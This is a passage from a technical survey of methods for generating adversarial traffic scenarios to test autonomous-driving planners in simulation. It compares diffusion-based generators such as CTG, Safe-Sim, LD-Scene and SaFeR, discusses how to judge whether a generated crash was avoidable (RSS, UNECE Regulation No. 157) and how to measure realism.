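| Five gradient steps per denoising step instead of one | 0.016 | 0.456 | 0.197 |
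| Network trained on controls only, not on positions | 0.018 | 0.206 | 0.282 |

Filtration alone barely reduces the violation, presumably because the model's unguided samples all break the limit by similar amounts. Combined with guidance, it halves the violation. Extra gradient steps make the vehicles follow the rule slightly more closely, but they also make the traffic less realistic and cause more failures. Optimising the finished trajectory as well reduces the violation to 0.013 but increases the failure rate to 18%.

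The last row shows that the realism measure can be misleading, because it doesn't reflect where the vehicles go. Training on controls alone gave by far the most realistic accelerations, yet 28% of the vehicles crashed or left the road.

### Reversing the no-collision rule

CTG's no-collision rule says that the distance between any two vehicles must always be greater than some threshold ε. A tester could turn it into an attack by reversing it:

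eventually, |p_adv − p_ego| < ε

where p_adv and p_ego are the positions of the adversary and the ego vehicle. Its robustness is ε minus the smallest distance between them over the trajectory. In the cut-in described earlier, suppose ε is 2 metres and the adversary would come no closer than 5 metres. The robustness is −3, and guidance pulls the adversary towards the ego vehicle at the moment when the two are closest.

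The tester has to name the two vehicles that should collide. Simply negating the no-collision rule would reward a collision between any pair, and guidance would bring together whichever two cars were closest. The other vehicles should keep the no-collision rule. CTG would also need an estimate of the ego vehicle's path over the next few seconds, because the planner, not CTG, controls that vehicle. Replanning every half-second would limit the harm done by a wrong estimate.

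A guided diffusion model can attack while the simulation runs, so the planner needs to drive through the scenario only once, whereas STRIVE reruns the planner through the whole scenario in each of 200 iterations. The adversary can also change its path if the ego vehicle brakes.

Zhong and colleagues tested no such rule, so CTG's results don't show how often it would succeed or how natural the adversary would look.

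### Instructions in plain language: CTG++

Writing STL formulas takes some expertise. *Language-Guided Traffic Simulation via Scene-Level Diffusion* (Zhong, Rempe and colleagues, 2023) introduced CTG++, which accepts instructions in English. GPT-4, a large language model, receives the user's request along with a few helper functions and examples of requests paired with code. It then writes code for a loss function, whose gradient guides the diffusion model. GPT-4 does not produce trajectories itself, which helps because it was not trained on traffic.

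CTG++ also replaces the traffic model. CTG denoises each vehicle separately, so a car may drive into one that slows down ahead of it. CTG++ denoises all the vehicles together with a transformer network. The network represents each vehicle's movement in that vehicle's own coordinate system and adds the distance, angle and speed of the others relative to it. Removing this relative information raised the failure rate in one test from 17% to 23%. Using a single coordinate system for the whole scene raised it to 89%, because the traffic quickly drifted into arrangements unlike those in the training data.

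The team tried two requests on 100 nuScenes scenes, with simulations of 10 seconds:

| Request | Model | Rule violation | Failure rate | Realism deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Vehicle A should always keep within 10-30m from vehicle B" | CTG | 0.000 | 34.3% | 0.077 |
| | CTG++ | 0.000 | 17.3% | 0.077 |
| "Vehicle A should collide with vehicle B" | CTG | 0.000 | 35.6% | 0.074 |
| | CTG++ | 0.000 | 26.4% | 0.085 |

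Both models satisfied GPT-4's loss functions almost perfectly, so the main benefit of CTG++ is that it disturbs the rest of the traffic less. The failure rate for the second request probably includes the collision the user asked for. In one example, CTG's two vehicles met off the road and a background car followed an oddly curved path, whereas CTG++ produced the collision on the road.

The collision request still doesn't test a driving system, because vehicles A and B are both simulated and guidance acts on all vehicles jointly. B can therefore help cause the crash, which a planner would try to avoid.

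These failure rates aren't comparable with those in the original CTG tests, because the simulations here were half as long and the team simulated only moving vehicles. Under the off-road rule, CTG failed in 17% of cases here, compared with 46% in the original tests.

CTG++ takes about a minute per scenario and can't handle complicated requests that depend on the map. It also doesn't automatically check the loss function that GPT-4 writes. This is a serious weakness for testing, because the code can run without errors and still reward the wrong behaviour. A tester should watch a few scenarios before generating thousands.

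### Steering one vehicle into the planner: Safe-Sim

Chang, Pittaluga and colleagues, in *Safe-Sim*, put a planner into the simulation and guided one vehicle to hit it. Their diffusion model follows CTG's design. It also denoises controls over 100 steps, uses the unicycle model and replans twice a second. The objective for each simulated vehicle has two parts:

J = ρ · (J_coll + J_v + J_ttc) + J_route + J_Gauss

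The weight ρ determines whether the vehicle attacks. For an adversary, J_coll rewards a small distance from the ego vehicle. J_v controls the relative speed of the two vehicles. J_ttc is based on the time to collision, which is how long the vehicles would take to collide if both kept their current velocity, and it favours fast approaches at angles the ego vehicle can't easily avoid.

The remaining terms constrain all the simulated vehicles. J_route penalises a vehicle for straying too far from a planned route along the lanes, and J_Gauss keeps the vehicles apart. It treats distance along a vehicle's heading differently from distance to the side, because a 3-metre gap is normal between vehicles in neighbouring lanes but dangerous between a vehicle and the one ahead.

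Chang and colleagues also let users choose the type of collision. A simple program finds where the lanes of the adversary and the ego vehicle cross, then proposes an adversary path by choosing an acceleration and a sideways offset likely to cause, say, a side impact. Safe-Sim then applies what the team calls partial diffusion: it adds noise to this path only up to step γ · 100 of the noising process and denoises it with guidance. With γ = 0.3, the path goes through 30 denoising steps and stays fairly close to the proposal, while with γ = 1 it starts from almost pure noise and keeps little of the proposal.

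The table compares Safe-Sim with STRIVE and DiffScene. DiffScene is a diffusion method that, according to Song and colleagues, first generates safe traffic and then applies safety-critical objectives. All three methods attacked the rule-based planner from the STRIVE experiments. The diffusion models were trained only on nuScenes, so the tests on nuPlan, a larger dataset, used recordings that were not in their training data.

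| Dataset | Method | Collisions with the adversary | Adversaries off the road | Other vehicles off the road | Realism deviation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Safe-Sim | 43.2% | 11.4% | 1.8% | 0.38 | 105 s |
| nuScenes | STRIVE | 36.4% | 11.4% | 2.2% | 0.85 | 427 s |
| nuScenes | DiffScene | 18.2% | 9.0% | 11.4% | 0.52 | 105 s |
| nuPlan | Safe-Sim | 80.0% | 11.7% | 9.4% | 0.27 | 173 s |
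| nuPlan | DiffScene | 56.7% | 5.0% | 14.0% | 0.42 | 177 s |

Safe-Sim's advantages over STRIVE in speed and realism are large, but its advantage in collisions is less certain. The three nuScenes collision rates are consistent with a test on 44 scenes, in which Safe-Sim would have had 19 collisions and STRIVE 16, and a difference of three could easily be chance. Chang and colleagues say Safe-Sim beat STRIVE on every measure, but the two methods' adversaries left the road equally often. DiffScene's figures come from the Safe-Sim team's reconstruction of that method.

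In a separate test of Safe-Sim, adversaries without its realism terms caused collisions in 53.5% of cases and left the road in 23.1%. Adding the terms reduced these figures to 23.9% and 13.8%. Adding partial diffusion as well raised the collision rate to 29.0% and more than tripled the variation in where the vehicles collided, which helps a tester who wants several different crashes from one scene.

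Chang and colleagues then attacked five planners: one that imitated human driving, one that used the Intelligent Driver Model, STRIVE's rule-based planner, BITS, and PDM-Closed, which won a planning competition on nuPlan in 2023.

| Planner | Collisions with the adversary | Collisions with other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human driving | 38.8% | 37.3% |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 49.3% | 58.2% |
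| STRIVE's rule-based planner | 34.3% | 37.3% |
| BITS | 16.4% | 19.4% |
| PDM-Closed | 26.9% | 50.7% |

Safe-Sim can clearly cause collisions for several kinds of planner. But the ego vehicle hit supposedly ordinary vehicles about as often as it hit the adversary, and nearly twice as often when the planner was PDM-Closed. Chang and colleagues count these collisions as successes too. Some may be real planner failures, as when a planner swerves away from the adversary into another lane. Others may happen because the simulated traffic drives badly. Repeating the runs with ρ set to zero for every vehicle would help separate the two.

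Safe-Sim's adversary sometimes hits another vehicle before it reaches the ego vehicle, and some of the collisions are not the planner's fault. The adversary's ability to react also makes it harder to compare planners. If two planners brake at different moments, the adversary responds differently to each, so the planners don't face the same test.

### Learning what leads to a crash: AdvDiffuser

People write the objective in CTG and Safe-Sim, but *AdvDiffuser* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a trained neural network. The network estimates how much reward a set of movements will eventually earn. Collisions with the ego vehicle increase the reward, and collisions among the other vehicles reduce it. The network's gradient guides a diffusion model, which generates latent vectors of the kind STRIVE uses.

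To train the reward network, Xie and colleagues picked a random target vehicle in each recording and replayed its movements while the traffic model generated many versions of the traffic around it. The network learned from the resulting collisions and near misses. To attack a new planner, a tester only has to update this small network through a short period of interaction, which the team calls a warm-up. Collision rates rose within 90 steps for every new planner they tried.

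The advantage of this approach is that it doesn't need to search every scene with the planner in the loop. AdvDiffuser generates traffic at more than 10 Hz, fast enough to run in real time, which STRIVE and AdvSim can't do. Against a rule-based planner, the methods performed as follows:

| Method | Collision rate | Other vehicles that hit one another | Distance from real driving statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
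| Log replay | 8.5% | 0.0% | 0.14 |
| AdvSim | 18.5% | 0.9% | 3.48 |
| STRIVE | 10.3% | 0.4% | 2.64 |
| AdvDiffuser | 11.0% | 0.3% | 2.49 |

These results are weak evidence that the attack works. AdvDiffuser's collision rate was about 2.6 percentage points higher than that of log replay, which doesn't attack. The percentages are consistent with a test on 426 scenes, with 47 collisions for AdvDiffuser, 44 for STRIVE and 36 for log replay. The comparison also disadvantages STRIVE, which ran for 20 rounds of optimisation instead of its usual 200.

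AdvDiffuser's results for transfer between planners are more encouraging. Xie and colleagues prepared each attack against one planner and used it against another. On the rule-based planner, AdvDiffuser's collision rate stayed at 11.0% after preparation against SimNet and rose to 11.5% after preparation against TrafficSim. AdvSim lost 13 to 14% of its successes in the same tests but still caused more collisions than AdvDiffuser, with a rate of about 16%.

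Xie and colleagues also tried diffusing trajectories directly instead of latent vectors. Even the closest samples ended an average of 931 metres from where the recorded vehicles had gone, compared with 2.2 metres for the latent version. CTG and Safe-Sim, however, work well without latent vectors. Both diffuse controls and use a vehicle model to compute the path, which probably prevents errors of this size.

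### Choosing the attack in words: LD-Scene

In *LD-Scene*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025) combined several of these ideas. They kept STRIVE's autoencoder and trained a 20-step diffusion model to generate its latent vectors. They had GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4, write the adversarial loss from a user's request, such as one for a car that overtakes at high speed and hits the ego vehicle.

The language model first classifies the requested attack as weak, medium or strong, based on words such as "gentle" for weak and "aggressive" for strong. It then chooses weights within a fixed range for that level and fills in a code template. LD-Scene runs the code in a short simulation, and if the code fails, the language model receives the error message and tries again. This addresses one of CTG++'s weaknesses, although code that runs without errors may still not do what the user intended.

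The table shows the results on nuScenes against a rule-based planner. LD-Scene generated ten candidates for each scene and kept the one with the lowest loss.

| Measure | AdvSim | STRIVE | LD-Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary hit the ego vehicle | 24.7% | 22.7% | 40.8% |
| Adversary hit another vehicle | 0.6% | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| Adversary left the road | 15.6% | 18.9% | 12.5% |
| Other vehicles left the road | 14.9% | 16.6% | 18.0% |
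| Adversary's acceleration | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.36 |
| Time per scenario | 338 s | 610 s | 229 s |

LD-Scene caused many more collisions than STRIVE in less than half the time. But its adversaries hit the wrong vehicle about five times as often and accelerated about 50% harder. Peng and colleagues treat the harder acceleration as a sign of an effective attack, but a tester who wants a believable driver might see it as a fault.

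Peng, Yao and colleagues reported the same figures for AdvSim and STRIVE. Their earlier latent diffusion method, which used hand-designed guidance objectives, caused slightly fewer collisions than LD-Scene but took less time. Letting a language model write the loss therefore seems to add some time without reducing the number of successful attacks.

Turning off parts of the guidance shows where the unrealistic driving comes from:

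| Guidance | Adversary hit the ego vehicle | Adversary left the road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 11.4% |
| Adversarial loss only | 39.7% | 13.2% |
| Adversarial loss and realism terms for the adversary | 39.2% | 10.7% |
| All terms | 40.8% | 12.5% |

The adversarial loss accounts for nearly all the collisions and adds less than 2 percentage points to the off-road rate. Even without this loss, the traffic model's vehicles leave the road in 11.4% of cases. This supports the suspicion from STRIVE's results that much of the off-road driving comes from the autoencoder or the map. Improving the traffic model would probably keep more adversaries on the road than adding more penalties to the attack.

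The aggressiveness setting partly controls the collision rate. Raising it from weak to medium increased the rate from 30.6% to 40.8%. Raising it again to strong made the adversaries accelerate harder and leave the road more often, but the collision rate fell slightly, to 39.3%. Medium is therefore the sensible default, and strong is useful mainly for testing how a planner handles violent manoeuvres.

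### Comparing collision rates between papers

The tests of Safe-Sim, AdvDiffuser and LD-Scene all included STRIVE, and all used nuScenes and a rule-based planner. STRIVE's results differed widely nonetheless:

| Test | STRIVE's collision rate | New method's collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-Sim | 36.4% | 43.2% |
| AdvDiffuser | 10.3% | 11.0% |
| LD-Scene | 22.7% | 40.8% |

The number of optimisation rounds explains some of the variation, but the choice of scenes probably explains more, because a planner is much easier to hit at a busy junction than on an empty road. Safe-Sim's 43.2% therefore doesn't show that it is a better attacker than LD-Scene. A tester choosing between them would have to run both on the same scenes with the same planner.

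### Newer ways to balance control and realism

All these methods add an adversarial objective to the objectives for realistic driving, or to a model trained on realistic driving, and someone must find weights that balance the two. *Causal Composition Diffusion Model for Closed-loop Traffic Generation* (2024) introduced CCDiff, which instead treats the problem as constrained optimisation. It is designed to satisfy the user's request as far as possible while keeping realism within set limits. This suits testing because a tester can more easily decide how much unrealistic driving to accept than how to weight collisions against realism. However, the limits are only as good as the measure of realism behind them, and CTG's version trained on controls alone showed how misleading such a measure can be.

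Another concern is that developers have to maintain a separate model for each purpose. *Versatile Behavior Diffusion for Generalized Traffic Agent Simulation* (2024) criticises guided models, including CTG, CTG++, DiffScene and Safe-Sim, for often being limited to particular tasks. This criticism seems less fair to CTG than to models designed only to attack, because CTG handled seven different rules or combinations of rules with one trained network.

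Recent work also tries to make guidance faster. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) generates all vehicles' movements jointly, starting from proposed trajectories, and applies guidance to a compact latent representation. This is meant to let users change how particular vehicles behave with little delay and without retraining. Speed matters more in closed loop than in an overnight search because the model must generate new trajectories every time the vehicles replan.

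## Checking that a generated collision could have been avoided

A crash that no driver could have prevented is little help in judging a planner, because a good one would have crashed too, and it gives the developer nothing to correct. Such crashes still raise the collision rates that researchers use to compare generators, and they may do harm when used in training. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that relying heavily on extreme scenarios can make a driving system worse in ordinary traffic.

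### How a few metres change the answer

In the cut-in described earlier, with the ego vehicle at 15 metres per second and the other car at a steady 10, the gap closes at 5 metres per second. If the gap is d metres when the car arrives and the planner takes t seconds to react, the braking it needs to avoid contact is

a = 5² / (2 · (d − 5t))

Suppose the car arrives 10 metres ahead and the planner reacts in 0.75 seconds. The gap shrinks by 3.75 metres before braking begins, leaving 6.25 metres, and braking at 2 metres per second squared is enough. If the car arrives 5 metres ahead, only 1.25 metres remain, and the planner must brake five times as hard, at 10 metres per second squared, which few cars can do.

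| Gap on arrival | Braking needed with an instant reaction | Braking needed after 0.75 s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1.25 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 5 m | 2.5 m/s² | 10 m/s² |
| 2 m | 6.25 m/s² | Contact before braking begins |
| 1 m | 12.5 m/s² | Contact before braking begins |

A planner has a fault worth correcting if it crashes after another vehicle cuts in 10 metres ahead. When the gap is only 2 metres, the crash mostly reflects where the search placed that vehicle, unless the planner could have swerved into a free adjacent lane.

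### Four tests that are easy to confuse

Researchers call a collision "avoidable", "feasible" or "solvable" when it passes any of several different tests:

- **Physically avoidable:** from the moment the danger appears, an instant reaction within the limits of the brakes and tyres would prevent contact.
- **Avoidable with hindsight:** a solver that knows how every other vehicle is going to move can find an ego path that touches none of them.
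- **Avoidable by a competent driver:** a driver with a normal reaction time, who sees only what has happened so far, would prevent the collision.
- **The ego vehicle's fault:** the ego vehicle broke a rule of good driving, whether or not it still had an escape at the end.

In the 10-metre cut-in, the collision is avoidable in all three senses. At 5 metres, it is physically avoidable, but a driver who needs 0.75 seconds to react would probably not avoid it by braking. At 1 metre, even an instant reaction would not prevent it.

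A solver given the adversary's trajectory in advance can still easily avoid the collision in the 1-metre case. It brakes at 1.25 metres per second squared for the four seconds before the adversary arrives, which slows the ego vehicle to 10 metres per second and leaves it 11 metres behind. But the lane change takes just under three seconds, so the solver starts braking about a second before the adversary starts to turn.

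Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, formally defines fault. As summarized by Ruan and colleagues, its rules require a driver to keep a safe distance ahead and to the side, not fight for the right of way, be cautious where visibility is limited, and avoid a collision whenever they can do so without causing another.

The safe distance allows for the car in front braking hard. If the follower doesn't accelerate while reacting, the distance is

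v_r · ρ + v_r² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, b is the braking the follower will at least achieve, and B is the hardest braking the front car might use. With a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and illustrative braking rates of 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the ego vehicle in the cut-in needs about 33 metres. A car that enters 10 metres ahead therefore creates the danger. But a planner that doesn't brake for it breaks the rule about avoiding collisions, so both can be at fault.

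A planner can also be at fault for a collision it could not avoid. If it drives too fast past a parked truck, it may be unable to avoid a pedestrian who steps out, but the speed is still its fault. A car hit from behind at a red light usually can't avoid the crash and isn't to blame for it, and a high share of generated rear-end crashes have no solution.

### What a solver with hindsight leaves open

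STRIVE's search for a way to avoid the collision succeeded for 86.8% of the rule-based planner's crashes. The search is given the adversary's path in advance, so the escape it finds may begin before there is any sign of danger. A successful search therefore shows only that the collision was avoidable with hindsight.

Allowing for reaction time does not remove all the advantage that hindsight gives a solver over a competent driver. The solver is given the adversary's whole path in advance, so it can choose a different ego path for each one. A driver has to act on what has happened so far, so if two scenarios look identical until a certain moment, the driver must do the same thing in both until then.

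An oncoming car might drift over the centre line and then veer left or right at the last instant. Either way, there is room on the other side, so a solver marks both versions as solvable. But if the ego vehicle has to start swerving before the other car veers, any driver will swerve the wrong way in one of the two versions. Similarly, braking early in the 1-metre cut-in is right only because the other car is about to turn, and a driver who always braked that early would slow down for every car in the next lane.

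STRIVE's search can also make the opposite error and classify an avoidable collision as unavoidable. It works inside a model of ordinary driving, so it may miss an escape that requires an abrupt swerve. The search is still useful for filtering out the worst cases, but to find out whether a competent driver could have avoided a crash, a tester has to run the scenario with a driver who doesn't know what is coming.

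### Learning where an escape exists: SaFeR

In *SaFeR*, Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026) check during scenario generation whether a collision can be avoided. Their traffic model predicts small pieces of movement, called motion tokens, as a language model predicts words. Each token pairs one of 63 accelerations with one of 63 yaw rates, giving 3,969 tokens. The model assigns each token a probability, and a bicycle model turns the chosen token into the vehicle's next position.

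Twice a second, SaFeR chooses the adversary's token in three steps:

1. It keeps the 20 most probable tokens, so that the adversary drives roughly as a person might.
2. It computes where each token would take the adversary, and a neural network estimates whether the ego vehicle could still escape.
3. Among the tokens that leave an escape, it picks the one that brings the adversary closest to the ego vehicle. If no token leaves an escape, it picks the one the network rates as least dangerous.

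The network estimates a value for each state s of the two vehicles:

V(s) = min over ego policies of ( max over time of h )

Here h is −1 while the vehicles are more than 0.3 metres apart and 16 when they are closer. The maximum over time shows whether they ever come too close, and taking the minimum means assuming that the ego vehicle drives as well as possible. If V is zero or less, the ego vehicle can avoid the collision. The set of all states where this is true is called the largest feasible region.

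Nobody can try every way of driving from every state, so Cui and colleagues approximate V by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored data instead of by driving. They collected 300,000 simulated interactions, in which the ego vehicle often drove imperfectly. An ordinary average would therefore make many situations look more dangerous than they are. To correct for this, the training loss penalises overly pessimistic estimates four times as heavily as overly optimistic ones, which pulls V towards the best outcomes seen in similar situations.

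Cui and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 Waymo scenes. They first measured how often the adversary hit an ego vehicle that repeated its recorded path. They then had DiffusionPlanner, which reacts to traffic, drive the ego vehicle and measured how often it avoided a collision. ADV-BMT, one of the rival methods, generates the adversary's movement backwards in time. FREA, whose way of approximating the feasible region SaFeR uses, is also designed to leave the ego vehicle an escape.

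| Method | Collisions on the recorded path | Solved by DiffusionPlanner |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% |
| Safe-Sim | 61.6% | 54.9% |
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% |
| SaFeR without the feasibility check | 82.7% | 52.7% |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% |

The feasibility check is clearly worthwhile, since it raised the solution rate by 34 percentage points while lowering the collision rate by about 7. With the check, in at least 63% of scenes the tested vehicle crashed when it followed its recorded path but avoided a collision when DiffusionPlanner drove, compared with at most 53% without the check. On nuPlan, which Cui and colleagues did not use to train the traffic model, SaFeR's collision rate was 75.7% and its solution rate was 80.1%.

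DiffusionPlanner has no access to the adversary's future path, so its escapes are better evidence that a collision was avoidable than STRIVE's are. However, it also drove the ego vehicle in a third of the interactions used to train the feasibility network. The network may have learned which situations this planner can handle, so the solution rate might be lower with an unrelated planner.

Another planner might avoid a crash that DiffusionPlanner fails to avoid. The low solution rate of ADV-BMT therefore doesn't prove Cui and colleagues' conclusion that most of its collisions are theoretically unavoidable.

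The method is also sensitive to the number of tokens it considers. Using 10 tokens instead of 20 lowered the collision rate to 20.3%. Using 50 raised it only to 79.4% and roughly tripled the statistical distance between the adversary's speeds and those of real drivers.

### Searching near the physical limit: ScenePilot

Ruan and colleagues object that FREA's feasible region depends on how a particular driving system behaves, so it does not separate what is physically possible from what that system can do. The objection also applies partly to SaFeR, because if no planner in its data ever escaped from a certain kind of situation, the network has little basis for learning that escape is possible.

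ScenePilot computes physical feasibility from a formula and learns the driving system's weaknesses separately. It searches for scenarios in which the system crashes even though the collision was physically avoidable.

The feasibility score σ starts from the RSS distances but removes the reaction time and lets both cars brake as hard as they can. If the ego vehicle follows another car and can't brake harder than that car, the smallest gap it needs is

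v_r² / (2a_r) − v_f² / (2a_f)

where a_r and a_f are the two cars' maximum braking rates. The score then gives credit for steering. If a collision ahead is t seconds away, a car with sideways acceleration a can move up to ½at² to the side before then. A positive σ means that the collision is avoidable. A negative σ is meant to show that no combination of braking and steering can prevent it.

That interpretation depends heavily on the braking limits. Ruan and colleagues limit braking to 3 metres per second squared for the ego vehicle and 4 for other vehicles. With these limits, the ego vehicle in the cut-in needs a gap of at least 25 metres to avoid a collision by braking alone, because the formula allows for the other car stopping. With 8 metres per second squared for both cars, the minimum falls to about 7.8 metres. A real car may therefore be able to avoid a collision quite easily in a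 frame that ScenePilot marks as infeasible.

ScenePilot assumes that the ego vehicle brakes gently but reacts instantly, and the effects of these assumptions partly cancel out. From 15 metres per second, the ego vehicle brakes at 3 metres per second squared and stops in 37.5 metres. A driver who takes 0.75 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in 30 metres. Below 9 metres per second, the driver needs more distance than the ego vehicle, so a positive score is weaker evidence that a competent driver could have avoided the collision.

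ScenePilot trains the adversary by reinforcement learning, while a small network estimates how likely the driving system is to crash. If σ is below a threshold ε, or about to fall below it, training favours making the scenario more feasible. Otherwise, it favours making a crash more likely. Raising ε forces the adversary to leave more room. In some of the scenarios, 37.6% of training runs ended in a collision when ε was below 0.1, compared with 10.7% when it was between 0.2 and 0.3, and none at 0.35. The crashes ScenePilot finds are therefore mostly close to the physical limit.

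Ruan and colleagues tested ScenePilot in SafeBench, a set of eight traffic situations in the CARLA simulator. Across three driving agents trained by reinforcement learning, its scenarios caused collisions in an average of 89.3% of runs, compared with 83.1% for ChatScene and 82.0% for ScenGE. ScenePilot also produced a smaller share of frames with a negative σ than ChatScene, excluding the last 0.8 seconds before impact, when Ruan and colleagues treat the collision as unavoidable.

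The collision rate describes selected scenarios, because Ruan and colleagues trained the adversary for 3,000 runs on each route and kept the ten most dangerous. Each agent also receives only four values: the distance to the next point on its route, its speed, its turning rate, and whether there is a vehicle in front. An agent that can't detect a car approaching from the side may be unable to avoid a physically avoidable collision.

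More capable driving systems crashed much less often. Ruan and colleagues used ScenePilot to generate 100 left-turn scenarios against CARLA's autopilot, then replayed them with other driving systems. The autopilot crashed in 11% of them, TransFuser in 16%, and the three reinforcement learning agents in 57% to 88%. In KING's scenarios, the autopilot crashed 9% of the time and TransFuser 4%, so ScenePilot still caused crashes more often in the capable systems.

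The best evidence that ScenePilot's crashes are avoidable comes from retraining. Ruan and colleagues trained one of the agents further on ScenePilot's scenarios, then tested it on critical scenarios from several generators, on routes it had not seen. Its collision rate fell from 85.4% to 7.2%, compared with 13.4% after training on ChatScene's scenarios. The agent had no access to the adversary's future path, so it must have found ways to avoid crashes without knowing that path. But they trained it separately for each of the eight situations, so it may have learned to expect a hazard in each one. They also chose the version with the fewest collisions among those that completed more than 30% of the route, a low threshold that could favour a very hesitant driver.

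### The careful driver in UN Regulation No. 157

Vehicle regulations offer a reference driver that doesn't depend on any particular planner. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes vehicle rules for many countries in and outside Europe. Its Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems (ALKS), which drive a car in its lane for extended periods. The United Nations lists it as in force since January 2021, with 57 parties. According to *ALKS*, a page by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, the original version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and the later 01 series allows lane changes and speeds of up to 130 km/h.

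UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) uses a "competent and careful human driver" as its general standard, and it sets numerical conditions for cut-ins. The system must avoid a collision if the other car holds a steady, lower speed, if its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and if the time to collision as it enters the lane is more than

v_rel / (2 · 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the difference in speed. The formula allows 0.35 seconds to react, followed by braking at 6 metres per second squared. For a difference of 5 metres per second, the limit is 0.77 seconds, or a gap of about 3.8 metres.

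The regulation therefore requires the system to avoid the 5-metre cut-in, which seemed unavoidable in the earlier calculation. The results differ because the two calculations start at different moments. The earlier one gave the planner no warning before the car arrived, while under the regulation, the system should use the 0.72 seconds in which the car was visibly moving sideways. A tester who calls a collision unavoidable should state when the calculation starts.

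An annex to UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) also offers two reference drivers as guidance on which cut-ins, cut-outs and sudden stops by the car ahead are preventable. (In a cut-out, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals another vehicle.) One of these drivers follows a fixed sequence, usually stated with these parameters:

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Sideways drift at which the driver notices a risk | 0.375 m from the lane centre |
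| Time to judge the risk | 0.4 s |
| Further delay before braking starts | 0.75 s |
| Time to reach full braking | 0.6 s |
| Full braking | 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) |

Suppose the car that cuts in is 10 metres ahead when its drift reaches 0.375 metres. The gap shrinks by 5.75 metres before the reference driver brakes and by another 3.0 metres during braking, which leaves 1.2 metres. If the car is only 5 metres ahead at that moment, the two collide before braking starts. The reference driver can avoid the collision only if the car is more than about 8.8 metres ahead.

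The other reference driver uses fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of danger instead of a single threshold, so it can start to brake gently before a conflict is certain. Neither driver perfectly models a careful person. In simulations of near-crash cut-ins, one generally reacted later than human drivers had, and the other reacted substantially earlier. A tester can run both on every generated cut-in with little compute. If both avoid the collision and the planner doesn't, the planner very probably made a mistake.

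The guidance doesn't cover junctions or pedestrians, so it doesn't apply to many of the scenarios that STRIVE and SaFeR generate. For those, the closest substitute is to run several unrelated planners and see whether any of them avoids the collision.

### The UN rules for driverless vehicles in late 2026

UNECE's forum has since extended the careful-driver standard to fully driverless vehicles. It adopted the first international regulation for these systems on 24 June 2026, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The January draft, described in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), requires them to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human.

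The rules are set out in two parallel texts, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the Global Technical Regulation requires virtual, track and road testing. Manufacturers must also present a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe, and monitor their vehicles after deployment. Generated scenarios would count towards the virtual testing.

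UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported the June vote as the approval of the rules, but the vote did not bring the UN Regulation into force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, numbered 185, to the participating countries on 30 July. Unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, it will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

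UNECE is also preparing guidance on what evidence manufacturers should provide. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a revised draft was due in September 2026. Until authorities settle how to interpret the standard, a developer who dismisses a generated crash as unavoidable should record which test the crash failed and the reaction time and braking limit used in that test.

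## Measuring whether a scenario is realistic

Even when a competent driver could have avoided a simulated collision, another vehicle may have started it with a manoeuvre that no real driver would make. Testers therefore need to know how closely the other vehicles resemble real traffic, but researchers have no agreed way to measure this. The earlier surveys that Zhou and colleagues reviewed all named scenario validation as a major difficulty, citing a lack of standard measures. Most developers of the methods described so far compare generated vehicles with recorded ones statistically. The alternative is to show people simulated traffic and ask them what looks real.

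### Judging one trajectory at a time

One way to judge a vehicle's driving is to compute how improbable its latent vector is under STRIVE's prior. If each of the vector's 32 numbers is rescaled so that the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the measure is

−log p(z) = ½ (z₁² + … + z₃₂²) + constant

Unlike many others, this measure takes the road and the surrounding traffic into account. But it depends on what the traffic model has learned, so it penalises realistic behaviour that is rare in the training data, such as a parked car pulling out. Values from different traffic models aren't comparable.

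A tester should check whether a vehicle's score falls within the range of scores for recorded vehicles, because the lowest score isn't the most realistic. Only a vehicle that does the average thing in every respect reaches the minimum, and few drivers drive that way. The squared components of a vector drawn at random from the prior add up to 32 on average, so such a vector scores about 16 above the minimum.

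A simpler check is whether anyone in the training data drove a similar path. The tester computes the average distance between the generated path and each recorded one, and keeps the smallest. But an average can hide a short, violent event. Suppose a path of 12 points, half a second apart, follows a recording exactly for ten points and then swerves, leaving the last two points 1.5 and 3 metres away. The average distance is only 0.375 metres, about half the figure for STRIVE's adversaries, although the car has crossed most of a lane in one second.

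The most similar recording usually comes from another street, so the tester has to move both paths to a common starting point and heading, which discards the map and the other traffic. An ordinary left turn then has a distance close to zero from the nearest recording, even if the car turns directly in front of an oncoming lorry. The smallest distance also depends on the size of the dataset, because adding recordings can reduce it but never increase it.

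Realism can also be measured as the distance between the simulated path and the one the driver took in the same scene. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, which describes a public competition in traffic simulation, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) object that a driver usually has several reasonable choices and the recording shows only one. The entry with the best overall score in 2023 was on average 3.86 metres from the recorded paths, while a weaker model that repeated its single most likely prediction was 2.50 metres away.

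### Comparing whole groups of vehicles

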